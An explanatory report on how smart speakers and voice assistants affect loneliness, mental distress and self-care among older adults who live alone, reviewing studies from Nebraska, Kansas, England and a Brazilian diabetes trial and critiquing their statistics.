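# Effects of everyday AI voice assistants on the well-being of older adults who live alone

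## What the devices do and how well-being is measured

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers in speech. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are the best-known examples. At home, people mostly use one through a smart speaker (a loudspeaker with microphones), such as an Amazon Echo, a Google Nest or, in South Korea, SK Telecom's NUGU. Some models add a screen and a camera for video calls.

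Companies sell these devices to the general public for playing music, checking the weather, setting timers and controlling lights. Older people who live alone often receive them from a relative or a city welfare office, partly in the hope that the device will ease loneliness. It might do so by providing a kind of company, making the day easier to manage, or making it simpler to call someone. It might also have no effect, or do harm. To judge between these possibilities, one needs to know something about how the devices work and what researchers' questionnaires measure. Studies use "well-being" to cover loneliness, depression, general mental distress, positive mood and the ability to look after oneself.

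### One request, step by step

An Amazon Echo's microphones are always on, but until someone says the wake word, the device only compares incoming sound with one acoustic pattern and keeps none of it. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, owners can choose among wake words such as "Alexa", "Echo" and "Computer". When the sound matches the pattern, a light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers. Software there checks the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds no match. This second check is meant to catch "false wakes", in which a voice on television or a visitor named Alex sets the device off.

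Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. Another program works out what she wants and where to route the request, a stage that Salesforce's course for Alexa developers calls natural language understanding. In a command-based assistant, the kind most homes have had until recently, the software picks the function that best fits the words from a fixed set. It then pulls out the details the function needs, such as a place and a day for a forecast or a title for a song. Outside firms supply many of the functions, which Amazon calls "skills". If the user does not name a skill, Amazon may send the content of the request to several of them and open the one that seems best able to respond.

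The chosen function returns an answer, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. Amazon then stores the recording, the transcript and the reply under the owner's account. The owner can replay or delete them, or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. The log reduces the owner's privacy, but it lets researchers count requests instead of relying on what participants remember.

A mistake at any stage spoils the result. Amazon gives the example of software mistaking "Austin" for "Boston" in a request for the weather. Other failures occur when the assistant tries to match what a person says to a function. Someone who says "I'm a bit low today" is not requesting a listed function, so a command-based assistant can only play a prewritten line or an apology. The whole process also needs an internet connection. Without one, some Echo models can still switch lights and plugs, but do little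 else.

### Reminders, routines and devices that speak first

The person has to start the exchange described above, but reminders and routines let the device start. A reminder is a message that the device speaks at a set time ("take your blood pressure tablet"). A routine links a trigger to a series of actions, so that at eight o'clock the speaker might say good morning, give the forecast and turn on the radio. The trigger can also be a sound. On some Echo models, the owner can select snoring or coughing and choose the hours when the device checks for it. Someone has to set up these features, usually in a phone app, and for an older person this may well be a relative.

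It matters that a device can speak first to people who live alone, because they then don't have to remember a command or want to talk. South Korean programmes rely heavily on devices that do this. The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) describes four older people whose local welfare centres gave them talking dolls or small robots. One of the dolls, Hyodol, reminds its owner to drink water, take medicine and go outside. These devices are not strictly smart speakers, though they run the same kind of software. Evidence about them applies only partly to speakers, since people may become more attached to a doll they can hold and pat than to a plastic cylinder.

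### Assistants built on a large language model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce plausible continuations of its input. An assistant built on one composes its reply word by word, without needing to find the user's sentence on a list, so it can respond to the remark about feeling low as readily as to the question about rain. It can also use earlier turns of the conversation to interpret a follow-up such as "and what about tomorrow?"

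Alexa+, Amazon's successor to the original Alexa, uses language models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Joining Alexa+ switches on "Follow Up Mode," which keeps the microphones open for a reply so that users don't have to repeat the wake word before each sentence. The software stores preferences and details that users mention, and Amazon designed the voice to sound excited or sympathetic depending on the subject.

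By late 2026 such assistants had moved from trials to ordinary homes, though unevenly. In the United States, Amazon has included Alexa+ in its Prime membership since February and charges other customers $19.99 a month (Amazon, 2026). Canada had a full release in June. As of October 2026, Alexa+ was also in "early access", a preliminary release that is free for eligible customers, in Mexico, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Germany, Austria, France, Brazil, Australia, India and, since 29 October, Japan (Amazon, 2026). South Korea, where public programmes for older people are most active, is not on the list. Google announced in 2025 that its own language model, Gemini, would replace Google Assistant on its home speakers. Older Echo devices that cannot run Alexa+ keep the original Alexa, so the name Alexa now covers two quite different kinds of assistant.

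Research lags behind this change. *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Corbett, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven studies of home voice assistants, all from 2019 to 2021 and therefore about command-based products. Results from an Echo of that period, good or bad, may not apply to a device that can hold a conversation.

### Living alone, social isolation and loneliness

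Living alone, social isolation and loneliness are different conditions, though people often confuse them in everyday talk and in much marketing. Living alone means being the only person in a household. Social isolation means having few contacts, which researchers measure by counting visits, phone calls, friends and memberships. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, and only the person concerned can report it. Corbett and colleagues stress that isolated people may not feel lonely, while people with many contacts may. For example, a widow who lives alone but has a daily phone call and sings in a choir may be neither isolated nor lonely.

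Living alone, social isolation and loneliness overlap only partly among older Americans. Pew Research Center's *A smaller share of older U.S. adults live alone today*, an analysis of census data, found that 26% of people aged 65 and over lived alone in 2023. National surveys that Corbett and colleagues cite found that 24% of people in that age group living outside institutions were socially isolated, and 43% of those aged 60 and over were lonely. The surveys differ in year and age range, so the comparison is rough. Still, even if every older American living alone were lonely, they would account for only 26 of the 43 percentage points, and about two in five lonely older people would have to live with someone. A programme that gives speakers to people because they live alone will reach many who are not lonely, and whose loneliness scores have little room to fall.

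In Pew Research Center's census analysis, one in five older adults who lived alone were in poverty, compared with 6% of other older adults. Living alone was more common among women (31%, compared with 19% of men) and people aged 85 and over (38%). Bowling Green State University's *Living Arrangements by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024* reports that a year later, about 10.4 million women and 5.4 million men aged 65 and over lived alone, nearly 16 million people in total.

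Older adults are more likely to live alone in Europe than in the United States. European Newsroom (2024), a joint site of European news agencies, reported 2023 figures from Germany's statistics office showing that 31.6% of people aged 65 and over in the European Union lived alone, and 34.6% in Germany, excluding care homes. RE+D Magazine (2026) gives an EU figure of 32.2% for 2025. In South Korea, the share rose from 16% in 2000 to 22.1% in 2024, according to The Korea Herald. The American share has fallen slightly from 29% in 1990 because fewer older women now live alone.

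### How many older people use a voice assistant

Estimates of how many older people use voice assistants range from about a quarter to about a half, mostly because surveys counted different things. The narrowest measure is having a smart speaker. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 24% of those aged 65 and over had one, compared with 35% of all adults and 41% of people in their thirties and forties. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, found in autumn 2025 that 35% of people aged 50 and over owned a "home assistant". That figure is higher partly because the survey included people under 65 and took place online, which leaves out people who do not use the internet.

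The broadest measure of use counts any voice assistant, including one on a phone. In the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging, which surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 in February 2025, 51% had used one in the past year. Of these users, 28% called the assistant very beneficial for living independently and safely at home, and another 52% called it somewhat beneficial. About 41% of people over 50 therefore both use a voice assistant and see some benefit for living at home. These are opinions about independence, given by people who had chosen to use the product, and they do not directly measure loneliness. Only 12% of people over 50 had ever used AI for social connection, whether by speaking or typing.

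Open-ended conversation with AI is even less common at this age. In the Pew Research Center survey, 23% of people aged 65 and over had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, up from 12% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Only 2% had used one for emotional support or advice, and 1% for companionship.

These percentages describe older people in general. Among those who live alone, one factor favours use of the devices and another limits it. Corbett and colleagues cite research in which households of one or two people used voice assistants more than larger households did. They also point out that set-up and many functions require a smartphone and home internet, whose monthly bills some older people cannot afford, and that poverty is most common among those who live alone.

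### The questionnaires and their ranges

Most studies that put a number on well-being use a standard questionnaire. The table lists the ones that matter most here.

| Measure | What it covers | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 3 items | Loneliness | 3 to 12 | More lonely |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | Loneliness | Average between 1 and 5 | More lonely |
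| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | Loneliness | 20 to 80 | More lonely |
| PHQ-9 | Depressive symptoms in the past two weeks | 0 to 27 | More depressed |
| SRQ-20 | Symptoms of mental distress in the past month | 0 to 20 | More distressed |
| WHO-5 | Positive mood and energy in the past two weeks | 0 to 25 | Better well-being |
| Katz index | Basic self-care, such as washing and dressing | 0 to 6 | More independent |
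| Lawton scale | Household tasks, such as shopping and managing medicines | 0 to 8 | More independent |

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the most used loneliness questionnaire. Its shortest form has three questions about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. The questions don't use the word "lonely", which makes them easier to answer for people who would be embarrassed to call themselves that. They also don't mention devices, so a man who enjoys chatting to his speaker every morning can truthfully give the same answers as before he got it.

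Scores from the three forms are not directly comparable. If someone's answer to a single question moves down one step, the total falls by 1 point out of 9 on the 3-item form (11% of the range) and by 1 out of 60 on the 20-item form (under 2%), while the average on the 8-item form falls by 0.125 out of 4 (about 3%). Scoring also varies between studies. The 3-item form runs from 3 to 12 with four options per question but from 3 to 9 with three, and some studies report the 8-item form as a sum of 8 to 32. A "two-point improvement" therefore means little without knowing which form was used. One remedy is the standardized effect size, d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation of the scores.

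The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, lists nine symptoms of depression, and respondents rate each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Doctors commonly investigate further when the total is 10 or more. Several of the symptoms, such as poor sleep, tiredness and loss of appetite, can also come from physical illness, so an older person's score may be high for reasons a voice assistant couldn't change. The SRQ-20, the World Health Organization's Self-Reporting Questionnaire, has twenty yes-or-no questions about symptoms such as headaches, worry and crying. The WHO-5 instead uses five positive statements, each rated from 0 to 5, and many researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100.

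Measures of daily functioning cover what a person can do without help. The Lawton scale includes using the telephone and taking medicines correctly, which a voice assistant can partly take over. A person's score could therefore improve after they get a smart speaker because the device is helping, even if their own abilities have not changed. That help may be enough for someone who wants to keep living at home.

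Some studies don't use the standard questionnaires. Corbett and colleagues reviewed seven studies, none of which had a control group. Two analysed customer reviews, and most of the others relied on interviews. Only one measured loneliness numerically, by asking its 11 participants every three months how often they felt lonely, from never to daily.

When researchers do measure change, they mostly use two designs. A single-arm study measures one group before and after the device arrives, with no comparison group. A randomized controlled trial assigns people by chance to receive the device or not and compares the two groups at the end. In many trials the second group is a waiting list, whose members get the device after the last measurement.

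## Company from the device itself

The simplest reason to give a lonely person a smart speaker is that it replies when spoken to. Someone who lives alone can say good morning and hear a voice say it back, even when no relative is free to talk on the phone, and without leaving the house. The hope is that enough of these small exchanges make a person feel less alone.

It is hard to test whether the device itself provides company, because the same speaker also plays music, gives reminders and places calls, and any of these could lower someone's loneliness score. Researchers have mostly looked for people who treat the device as a person and checked whether they benefit more than others.

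### Why a lonely person might treat a speaker as a person

The usual explanation is that people who lack human contact want more of it, which makes them quicker to see human traits in things that are not human, a tendency psychologists call anthropomorphism. They greet the speaker, thank it, or ask how old it is. On this account, its replies give them a little of what a chat with a neighbour would, and over some weeks they begin to feel less lonely.

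In 2007, before smart speakers went on sale, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory with three reasons why people anthropomorphize. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when something unfamiliar looks or sounds human. They want to predict what a thing will do, and imagining intentions helps. They also want company. A woman's name and voice encourage anyone to anthropomorphize a speaker, but if the theory is right, lonely people should do so more than others.

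Experiments give some support to the idea that loneliness leads people to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews work in which people who felt cut off from others were more likely to describe pets as thoughtful and sympathetic, and volunteers who had been made to feel lonely were more likely to report believing in God or angels. Reminding people of their relationships weakened the tendency. Outside the laboratory the link looks weak. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* gives a correlation of 0.22 between loneliness and anthropomorphism in a sample of young adults, so loneliness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anthropomorphism. Lonely people may not even need a reply to feel a bond. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*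 cites research in which lonelier older viewers of television shopping channels were more likely to feel a bond with the presenters.

The best test so far of whether treating a machine as a person lowers loneliness used a chatbot. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), two researchers at Princeton University randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot or a control group. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). As the theory predicted, people who wanted more connection anthropomorphized the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. A chatbot is not a smart speaker, but it converses much better than the command-based devices in the studies below.

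### The two Nebraska studies

In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021), Jones, Hanus and colleagues tested the explanation on 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone in an independent living facility in the American Midwest. All had passed a short test of memory and thinking, and none owned a smart speaker. The researchers, mostly from the University of Nebraska, set up an Amazon Echo in each apartment, taught the resident to use it and left a list of 100 commands to choose from.

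For the first four weeks, participants had to use the device at least five times a day. The researchers could see the log of requests and reminded anyone who fell short. For the next four weeks, participants could use it as much or as little as they liked. They averaged 18 uses a day in the compulsory period and 10 a day afterwards, so they evidently found the device worth talking to.

Jones and colleagues measured loneliness with the 8-item UCLA scale before the Echo arrived and again after four weeks. The average score fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.01). This is a small change, equivalent to slightly less than two of the eight answers moving by one step. Loneliness was also low at the start. An average near 2 means that the typical resident disagreed with most of the statements about being lonely, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some participants were probably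 not very lonely at the start because they had neighbours and communal life close at hand. They did not measure loneliness at week eight, so their results do not cover loneliness during the weeks when people chose how often to talk to the device.

To study anthropomorphism, two coders went through the logs and picked out 901 requests that contained human-like talk. They sorted these into four kinds:

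- greetings, such as "good night" or telling Alexa that one was home
- comments and questions that addressed the device as "you"
- polite requests, with a "please" or a "can I"
- reactions to something the device had just said

That comes to about one human-like remark per person per day. Daily use fell from 18 to 10 times per person, so the group would have made roughly 12,500 requests over the eight weeks. About 93% of them were therefore plain requests for things like music, weather and the time.

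Jones and colleagues then tested which kinds of talk predicted a larger fall in loneliness over the first four weeks. Only greetings did, not politeness, reactions or comments. With the other predictors held equal, loneliness fell by about one standard deviation more than average in a person whose number of greetings was one standard deviation above average (coefficient 1.08). Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because people greet and take leave of the device when they wake, come home or go to bed, the times when a home is most likely to feel empty. They conclude that loneliness subsides as a person anthropomorphizes the device.

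Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), part of the same team, studied the amount of interaction instead in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*. They followed 15 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone, quite possibly many of the same people, under the same rules. Loneliness fell from 2.20 to 1.98, with individual changes ranging from a 0.25-point increase to a full-point decrease. The fall in loneliness correlated with the time people spent interacting with the device (r = 0.46) but not with the number of words they spoke to it (r = -0.10). Yan and colleagues conclude that lasting engagement matters more than the amount of talking. They suggest that long use reflects a comfort with the device that lets it stand in for companionship.

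Participants used the device so little that this is hard to believe. They interacted with it for an average of 49 minutes over the four weeks, less than two minutes a day, and the heaviest user reached only 96 minutes. These totals can hardly include music playback. Each participant spoke about 2,000 words to the device, or 72 a day. If they used it 18 times a day, as Jones and colleagues reported for their participants, a typical use took four words and six seconds. Such brief exchanges may have made someone feel accompanied, but they are very different from a visit.

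The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Yan and colleagues tested only for a positive correlation. Under the more usual test, which allows for a positive or negative link, a correlation of 0.46 among 15 people has a p-value of about 0.08, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

Yan and colleagues further argue that speaking helps indirectly, because people who said more also spent longer with the device. But their coefficients imply that among people who spent the same time with it, those who said more improved less. A one-standard-deviation increase in words went with 0.65 standard deviations more time, and a one-standard-deviation increase in time went with 0.91 standard deviations more improvement among people who had said equally much. Multiplying the two gives an indirect benefit of about 0.59. The overall relation between words and improvement was -0.10, so the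 direct relation must be about -0.69. Perhaps listening did more good than speaking, but with 15 people the result could as easily be an accident.

Larger samples show a similar pattern for frequency of use. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that followed 291 older people living alone, in which frequent use of a smart speaker was associated with a reduction in loneliness two months later. The participants chose how much to use the speaker, though, and people whose health or mood is improving may well take to a new device more readily.

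### Did greeting the device help?

The greeting result is the most specific evidence that the exchange itself matters, but differences in starting loneliness could also explain it. Participants who were lonelier at the start greeted the Echo more often. Someone one standard deviation lonelier than average made about 18 more greetings over the eight weeks, and starting loneliness accounted for 42% of the variation in greetings. Lonelier people also have more room to improve. A resident who starts at 3 can fall by two points, while one who starts at 1.25 can fall by only a quarter of a point. High scores also tend to drift back towards the average on a second measurement, whatever happens in between. The people who greeted the Echo most may therefore have been those whose scores would have fallen anyway. Including starting loneliness in the model alongside greetings would test this, but Jones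 and colleagues did not do so.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much starting loneliness could explain the link between greeting the device and becoming less lonely. Scores did not bunch together by week four, as they would have if the loneliest people had made most of the gains. Their standard deviation was 0.42 before and 0.45 after. Yan and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.34 for the individual changes. Together, these figures imply that starting loneliness correlated with the later fall at only about 0.3. Starting loneliness correlated with greetings at about 0.65. Multiplying the two correlations gives about 0.2, which is the correlation expected between greetings and the fall even if greeting the device had no effect.

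Room to improve probably explains some, but not all, of the greeting result. The size of that result is very unreliable, however. The model had six predictors for 16 people, so it could fit quirks of this particular group. The standardized coefficient for greetings was 1.08, and a value above 1 can only arise when predictors overlap. People who greeted the device a lot presumably also made comments and asked it questions, which made the effects of these habits hard to separate. The coefficient for comments was -0.43, and a few different residents might have reversed the two.

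Another possibility is that people who enjoyed the Echo both greeted it more and gave kinder answers to the researchers who had brought it.

A third study from the same group, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), gave 34 people living alone a daily routine to follow for 12 weeks. The routine included saying good morning and good night to Alexa, asking it for a joke, a riddle and a short meditation, and calling people they already knew. Everyone in a given facility received the same device, either an Echo Dot, which has no screen, or an Echo Show, which has one. Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4. According to *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, the median fall was 0.45 with the screen and 0.15 without it.

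Both groups had a voice that returned their greetings, but they did not improve by similar amounts, which suggests that the returned greeting wasn't the main cause of the improvement. The screen may have helped by making calls to friends and family more satisfying, or the facilities may have differed in ways unrelated to the devices. Because no group went without a device, it is also unclear how much either group would have changed over the 12 weeks anyway.

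Other work relies heavily on these few studies. For example, the AI section of *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 systematic review, is based on a single study of an Echo among people aged 75 and over.

### A friend while it is talking

In *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) give reasons to doubt that counting greetings shows how people see the device. They placed an Echo Dot with each of seven people aged 65 to 83, six of whom lived alone. All seven used computers or phones less than once a day. Over three weeks, the researchers interviewed each person four times, collected a short daily report by automated phone call and read the device logs.

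All seven participants called Alexa "she" at some point. One said she did this to avoid saying the name, which would have woken the device. Most said "please" and "thank you", and one said her mother had raised her that way. Such words can be habit, which may be why polite requests predicted nothing in the 2021 study by Jones and colleagues.

In the interviews, people changed their minds about the device, sometimes within a sentence. One woman called it a "phantom friend" but also said she knew it was not a real person. Another thought of it as an object when it was silent and as a person when it was answering her. The assistant seemed more like a person when it used someone's name or returned a greeting, and less like one when a chat feature asked questions without following up on the answers. One man who first described it as a companion later asked the interviewer to scratch that word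 and call it "a good object to have". Two women felt odd or silly talking to a machine at first, but by the third week one thought of it as an invisible friend and the other was wishing it good morning.

The participants who valued the device's company most tended to be those who spoke of missing people. One widow had company in the evenings, when a group of residents sat together in the lobby and said goodnight to one another, but she missed having somebody say goodnight to her in her own home after she had put on her pyjamas. The device did this for her. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that talking to Alexa relieved moments of loneliness but not a general feeling of it.

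The questions on the UCLA Loneliness Scale don't cover devices, so they could miss a real benefit from a pleasant half-minute with a voice assistant at bedtime. For the same reason, a few such moments wouldn't explain a fall in the score unless they add up to more than people report.

Some people feel accompanied without treating the device as a person. Hanley and Azenkot (2021), in *Understanding the Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed four residents of a retirement home who owned smart speakers and had taken a six-week class run by Amazon. A woman in her eighties said she did not greet Alexa when she came in, but that having it there still gave her the idea "that you're not alone". A man in his eighties wasn't sure whether it was a friend, but thought he was not alone if he could reach out by voice and get music. A researcher who counted greetings would conclude that neither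 anthropomorphizes the device much, yet both described the feeling of company that anthropomorphism is meant to explain.

### Presence and control

*Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) gives the warmest account of the device as company. It describes five residents of one supported housing scheme in England, average age 90, who each had a Google Home speaker for eight weeks. All were widowed, and three said at the start that they were lonely some or all of the time.

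Jack, aged 92, was the loneliest participant. He had lost his wife after 76 years and found the hours after the evening meal the worst, when everyone went back to their rooms. Eight weeks later he said that the speaker kept him company and that going without it would be like losing somebody in his flat. Such strong attachment carries risks. Jean, 87, liked having "a presence in the room", but said that she always felt lonely and that this was part of her personality. Her case fits the distinction Pradhan and colleagues draw, because she felt accompanied at certain moments but did not think of herself as less lonely in general.

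Astell and Clayton say the speaker helped by providing a sense of presence and by giving its owner control. Someone who wants to hear from family has to wait for a call or hope the other person picks up, and many older people feel they do most of the waiting. But a speaker responds whenever its owner likes. This explanation does not require anyone to mistake the device for a person, and it would fit the man in the retirement home who could reach out and get music.

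The five residents used their speakers in ways that fit control better than conversation. They listened to the radio and to music, asked for crossword answers and set alarms. Angela used hers only for audio and said it filled the gap between television programmes. Peter, aged 95, came closest to calling the speaker a friend, although he was not lonely, got on well with everyone and read a neighbour's letters to her. The theory that lonely people humanize devices most would not have predicted this.

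The findings call for some caution because a housing provider and a technology company started the project to ease residents' loneliness, and the house manager chose who would take part. Astell and Clayton asked a standard question about loneliness before the speakers arrived but relied on interviews afterwards, so there is no second score to compare with the first. The five stories are good evidence that a speaker can feel like company to a very old person, but they don't show how often this happens.

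### When scores and interviews disagree

The largest improvement in this group of studies was in Kansas. Chen and Spaulding (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Powered Alexa Assistant on Loneliness in Homebound Older Adults*, gave an Echo Show to 105 people aged 65 and over who received home care and rarely or never went out without help. Nearly nine in ten were at least moderately lonely, so they had far more room to improve than the 16 Nebraska residents. Over six months their average score on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale fell from 47.3 to 36.5. This is about 0.9 of the starting standard deviation, compared with about 0.55 in the Nebraska study. The scores also drew much closer together, which means the loneliest people improved most.

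Only 78 participants completed the second survey. Most of the others withdrew, although Chen and Spaulding found no significant difference in initial loneliness between those who stayed and those who left. The study had no comparison group. It ran from December 2023 to August 2024, and each person's two surveys were six months apart, so the first must have been in winter and the second in summer. The change of season could matter a good deal for housebound people in a mostly rural area, and Chen and Spaulding list it among the possible causes.

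Even if the Echo Show caused the whole drop in loneliness, the study can't show that the device's company was the reason. The training also covered calls, reminders, music and news, and for privacy reasons nobody recorded which features participants used. Chen and Spaulding acknowledge that the UCLA scale may not measure companionship from a device. If so, the drop of nearly eleven points is more likely to reflect calls, visits or summer than conversation with Alexa.

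Among these researchers, only Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *"I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone"*, used both a standard loneliness score and direct questions about whether the device was company. They gave an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb to 13 people living alone in the Midwest, 12 of them women, with an average age of 76. None had used a home voice assistant before. After eight weeks, 12 of the 13 said that their sense of social connection had not changed. All of them described the device mainly as a useful tool. One could not see how "that gadget" would help anyone with loneliness, and another had hoped it would feel more like a person was there.

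Twelve participants appreciated the device's quiet presence, and eleven liked small things such as a greeting, a joke or music that broke the silence. One participant described these as "signs of life". When she asked for good news, a story about land in Rhode Island becoming a nature reserve turned her mood around that day. But people ran into trouble when they wanted to keep talking. The article's title comes from a participant who received a personal greeting, wanted to reply and found that the device had already stopped listening. As a command-based assistant, the Echo Dot could offer an opening line but little further conversation.

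Tang and colleagues found that the average loneliness score of their 13 participants improved from 6.62 to 7.92. They used the three-item UCLA scale with the scoring reversed, so 3 is most lonely and 9 is least lonely. Participants gave 39 answers both before and after the study, and these moved a net 17 steps in the less lonely direction. The lowest individual score rose from 4 to 7.

Two explanations could reconcile this with what the participants said. The device may have helped them without their noticing, by giving the day more structure or prompting a laugh with a grandchild. Alternatively, the study itself may have helped. The researchers checked in with every participant each week for eight weeks and visited twice, with at least two people each time. That is a fair amount of company for someone who lives alone, and most of these studies involved similar visits. Tang and colleagues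 do not claim a measurable change in loneliness, which seems right. Their results are also a reason for caution about the other studies, because a reader with only the scores would have concluded that the Echo Dot was a good companion.

An assistant that can keep a conversation going might do better. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 older people in Guangzhou and found that those who used conversational AI for company were less lonely, though a single survey cannot show whether the use or the lower loneliness came first. In the design study *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents*, residents of affordable housing most valued a way for neighbours and housing staff to check on one another. They saw the point of a companion that remembered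 earlier conversations, but they first wanted somebody to notice if they were not all right.

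## Reminders, music and practical help

A smart speaker might also improve someone's life simply by being useful. All 13 people in the study by Tang and colleagues described their Echo Dot mainly as a tool. For example, a woman whose speaker reminds her to take her tablets may feel physically better and spend less of the day wondering whether she took them.

Reminders should matter most to people who live alone, because nobody else is at home to ask whether they have taken their tablets. Almost half of older people do not take their medicines as prescribed, often because they forget, according to research cited in *Interactive virtual assistance for mental health promotion and self-care management* (da Costa, Matzenbacher and colleagues, 2024).

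Voice control also lets people use a device without their hands or eyes. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) mentions arthritis and tremors that make typing hard, poor sight that makes small text unreadable, and the trouble some people have crossing a room to a computer. One participant liked voice commands because her worst pain was in her hands. Playing music is easier too, since the listener only has to name a song. For someone with no job and nobody else's mealtimes to keep, morning and evening routines can give the day some structure.

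If a speaker helps in these ways, the benefit should appear mainly as better self-care and less distress. Loneliness might not change at all.

### The IVAM-ED trial

The strongest evidence for practical help comes from IVAM-ED, a randomized controlled trial in Porto Alegre, Brazil, reported in *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*. Matzenbacher, da Costa and colleagues (2026) assigned 112 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes to an Echo Dot for 12 weeks or to their usual care. On average, participants were 72.5 years old and had lived with diabetes for 17 years. Most were poor, and only a quarter had finished secondary school.

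The researchers visited each home in the speaker group to install the device and set it to speak without being asked. As da Costa and colleagues describe in the trial's protocol, it did the following:

- reminded people to take their medicines and insulin at the times their doctor had prescribed
- reminded them to test their blood sugar
- gave short health tips at two times of day that the person had chosen
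- played a five-minute podcast on exercise, diabetes, mental health or food, with a new episode each week

Saying "good morning" to the device brought a weather forecast, and "good night" brought soft music. People could also use all the ordinary functions.

The control group received a booklet and the address of a web page with the same tips and podcasts, but had to look for the information. Researchers phoned everyone every two weeks, five times in all, and called the control group once more to make up for the installation visit.

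The table shows the difference between the speaker group and the control group after 12 weeks. The full adjustment accounts for starting score, age, sex, education, income and the result of a test of thinking and memory.

| Outcome | Difference, adjusted for starting score (95% CI) | Difference, fully adjusted (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental distress (SRQ-20, 0 to 20) | -1.28 (-2.51 to -0.04) | -1.46 (-2.73 to -0.19) |
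| Perceived stress (0 to 56) | -2.47 (-5.63 to 0.68) | -3.00 (-6.20 to 0.20) |
| Quality of life (0 to 100, higher is better) | 8.20 (2.47 to 13.93) | 9.46 (3.65 to 15.26) |
| Diabetes self-care (11 to 55, higher is better) | 3.17 (1.39 to 4.96) | 3.40 (1.61 to 5.19) |
| Blood sugar (HbA1c, percentage points) | -0.47 (-0.84 to -0.10) | -0.48 (-0.85 to -0.11) |

The main outcome was mental distress, measured with the SRQ-20. People with a speaker reported between one and two fewer symptoms than people without one. Matzenbacher and colleagues give the standardized effect size as 0.41, or 0.48 after full adjustment, but they seem to have divided by the spread of scores that remained after adjustment. Dividing by the spread of the starting scores, as for the loneliness studies above, gives only about 0.26 and 0.30. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.68, based on a trial of a chatbot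 for depression and anxiety. The confidence interval for the simpler comparison almost reaches zero, so the true effect could be negligible.

### Could participants have been kind to the speaker?

Participants learned their group by text message after the first assessment, and the staff who questioned them at week 12 also knew it. Participants who got a speaker might have played down their symptoms out of gratitude, and those who had hoped for one but got a booklet might have exaggerated theirs. There is little sign of exaggeration, because the control group's distress score at the end was 7.66, close to the starting average of about 7.5 for the two groups together, but the effect of gratitude is harder to rule out.

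HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, is a useful check because it does not depend on what participants report. Matzenbacher and colleagues argue that its improvement supports the validity of their findings. The improvement is good evidence that the speaker, or the experience of being given one, changed what people did, but it does not show that their answers about distress were unbiased. Reminders could have improved their blood sugar while gratitude led them to report less distress.

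The blood sugar result has its own uncertainties. HbA1c was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers describe these results as exploratory because they did not correct for multiple tests. Average HbA1c started at roughly 7.9% in both groups, then fell to 7.6% in the speaker group and rose to 8.0% in the control group. That rise accounts for about a third of the gap. Participants' doctors also kept adjusting their medication during the trial.

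It is also unclear whether the medicine reminders were responsible. They covered everything the doctor had prescribed, so if people had simply taken more of their tablets, their blood pressure and cholesterol might also have improved, but neither differed between the groups. The glucose tests and food advice may have mattered more, or the trial may have been too small to detect the other changes.

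A smaller trial that Landucci and colleagues describe comes closer to separating the effect of practical help from that of company. All 34 participants, who had type 2 diabetes and were 55 on average, used a smart speaker. In one group, the speaker only prompted people to log their insulin and blood sugar, while in the other it also used those figures to tell them how much insulin to take. The second group reached the right dose sooner and reported a larger fall in distress about their diabetes. Since both groups had a device talking to them, the difference probably came from the advice. However, the participants were much younger than most of those in this report, and distress about diabetes is only a small part of well-being.

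Participants in IVAM-ED could live with a spouse or children, and someone whose wife already reminds him to take his tablets may gain less from a speaker than a man who lives alone. The researchers also did not measure loneliness, which can persist even when a person has fewer headaches and worries less.

Results for particular groups suggest that the oldest people may benefit least. The gap in distress was larger among participants under 75 (-1.93) and among those with no sign of cognitive decline on a screening test (-3.27). Matzenbacher and colleagues suggest that people who are older, have less schooling or have memory problems may find the device harder to get used to. Since living alone becomes more common with age, the average result might be too optimistic for many people who live alone. However, the researchers did not test whether the results really differed between groups, and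 the groups were so small that the pattern could be chance.

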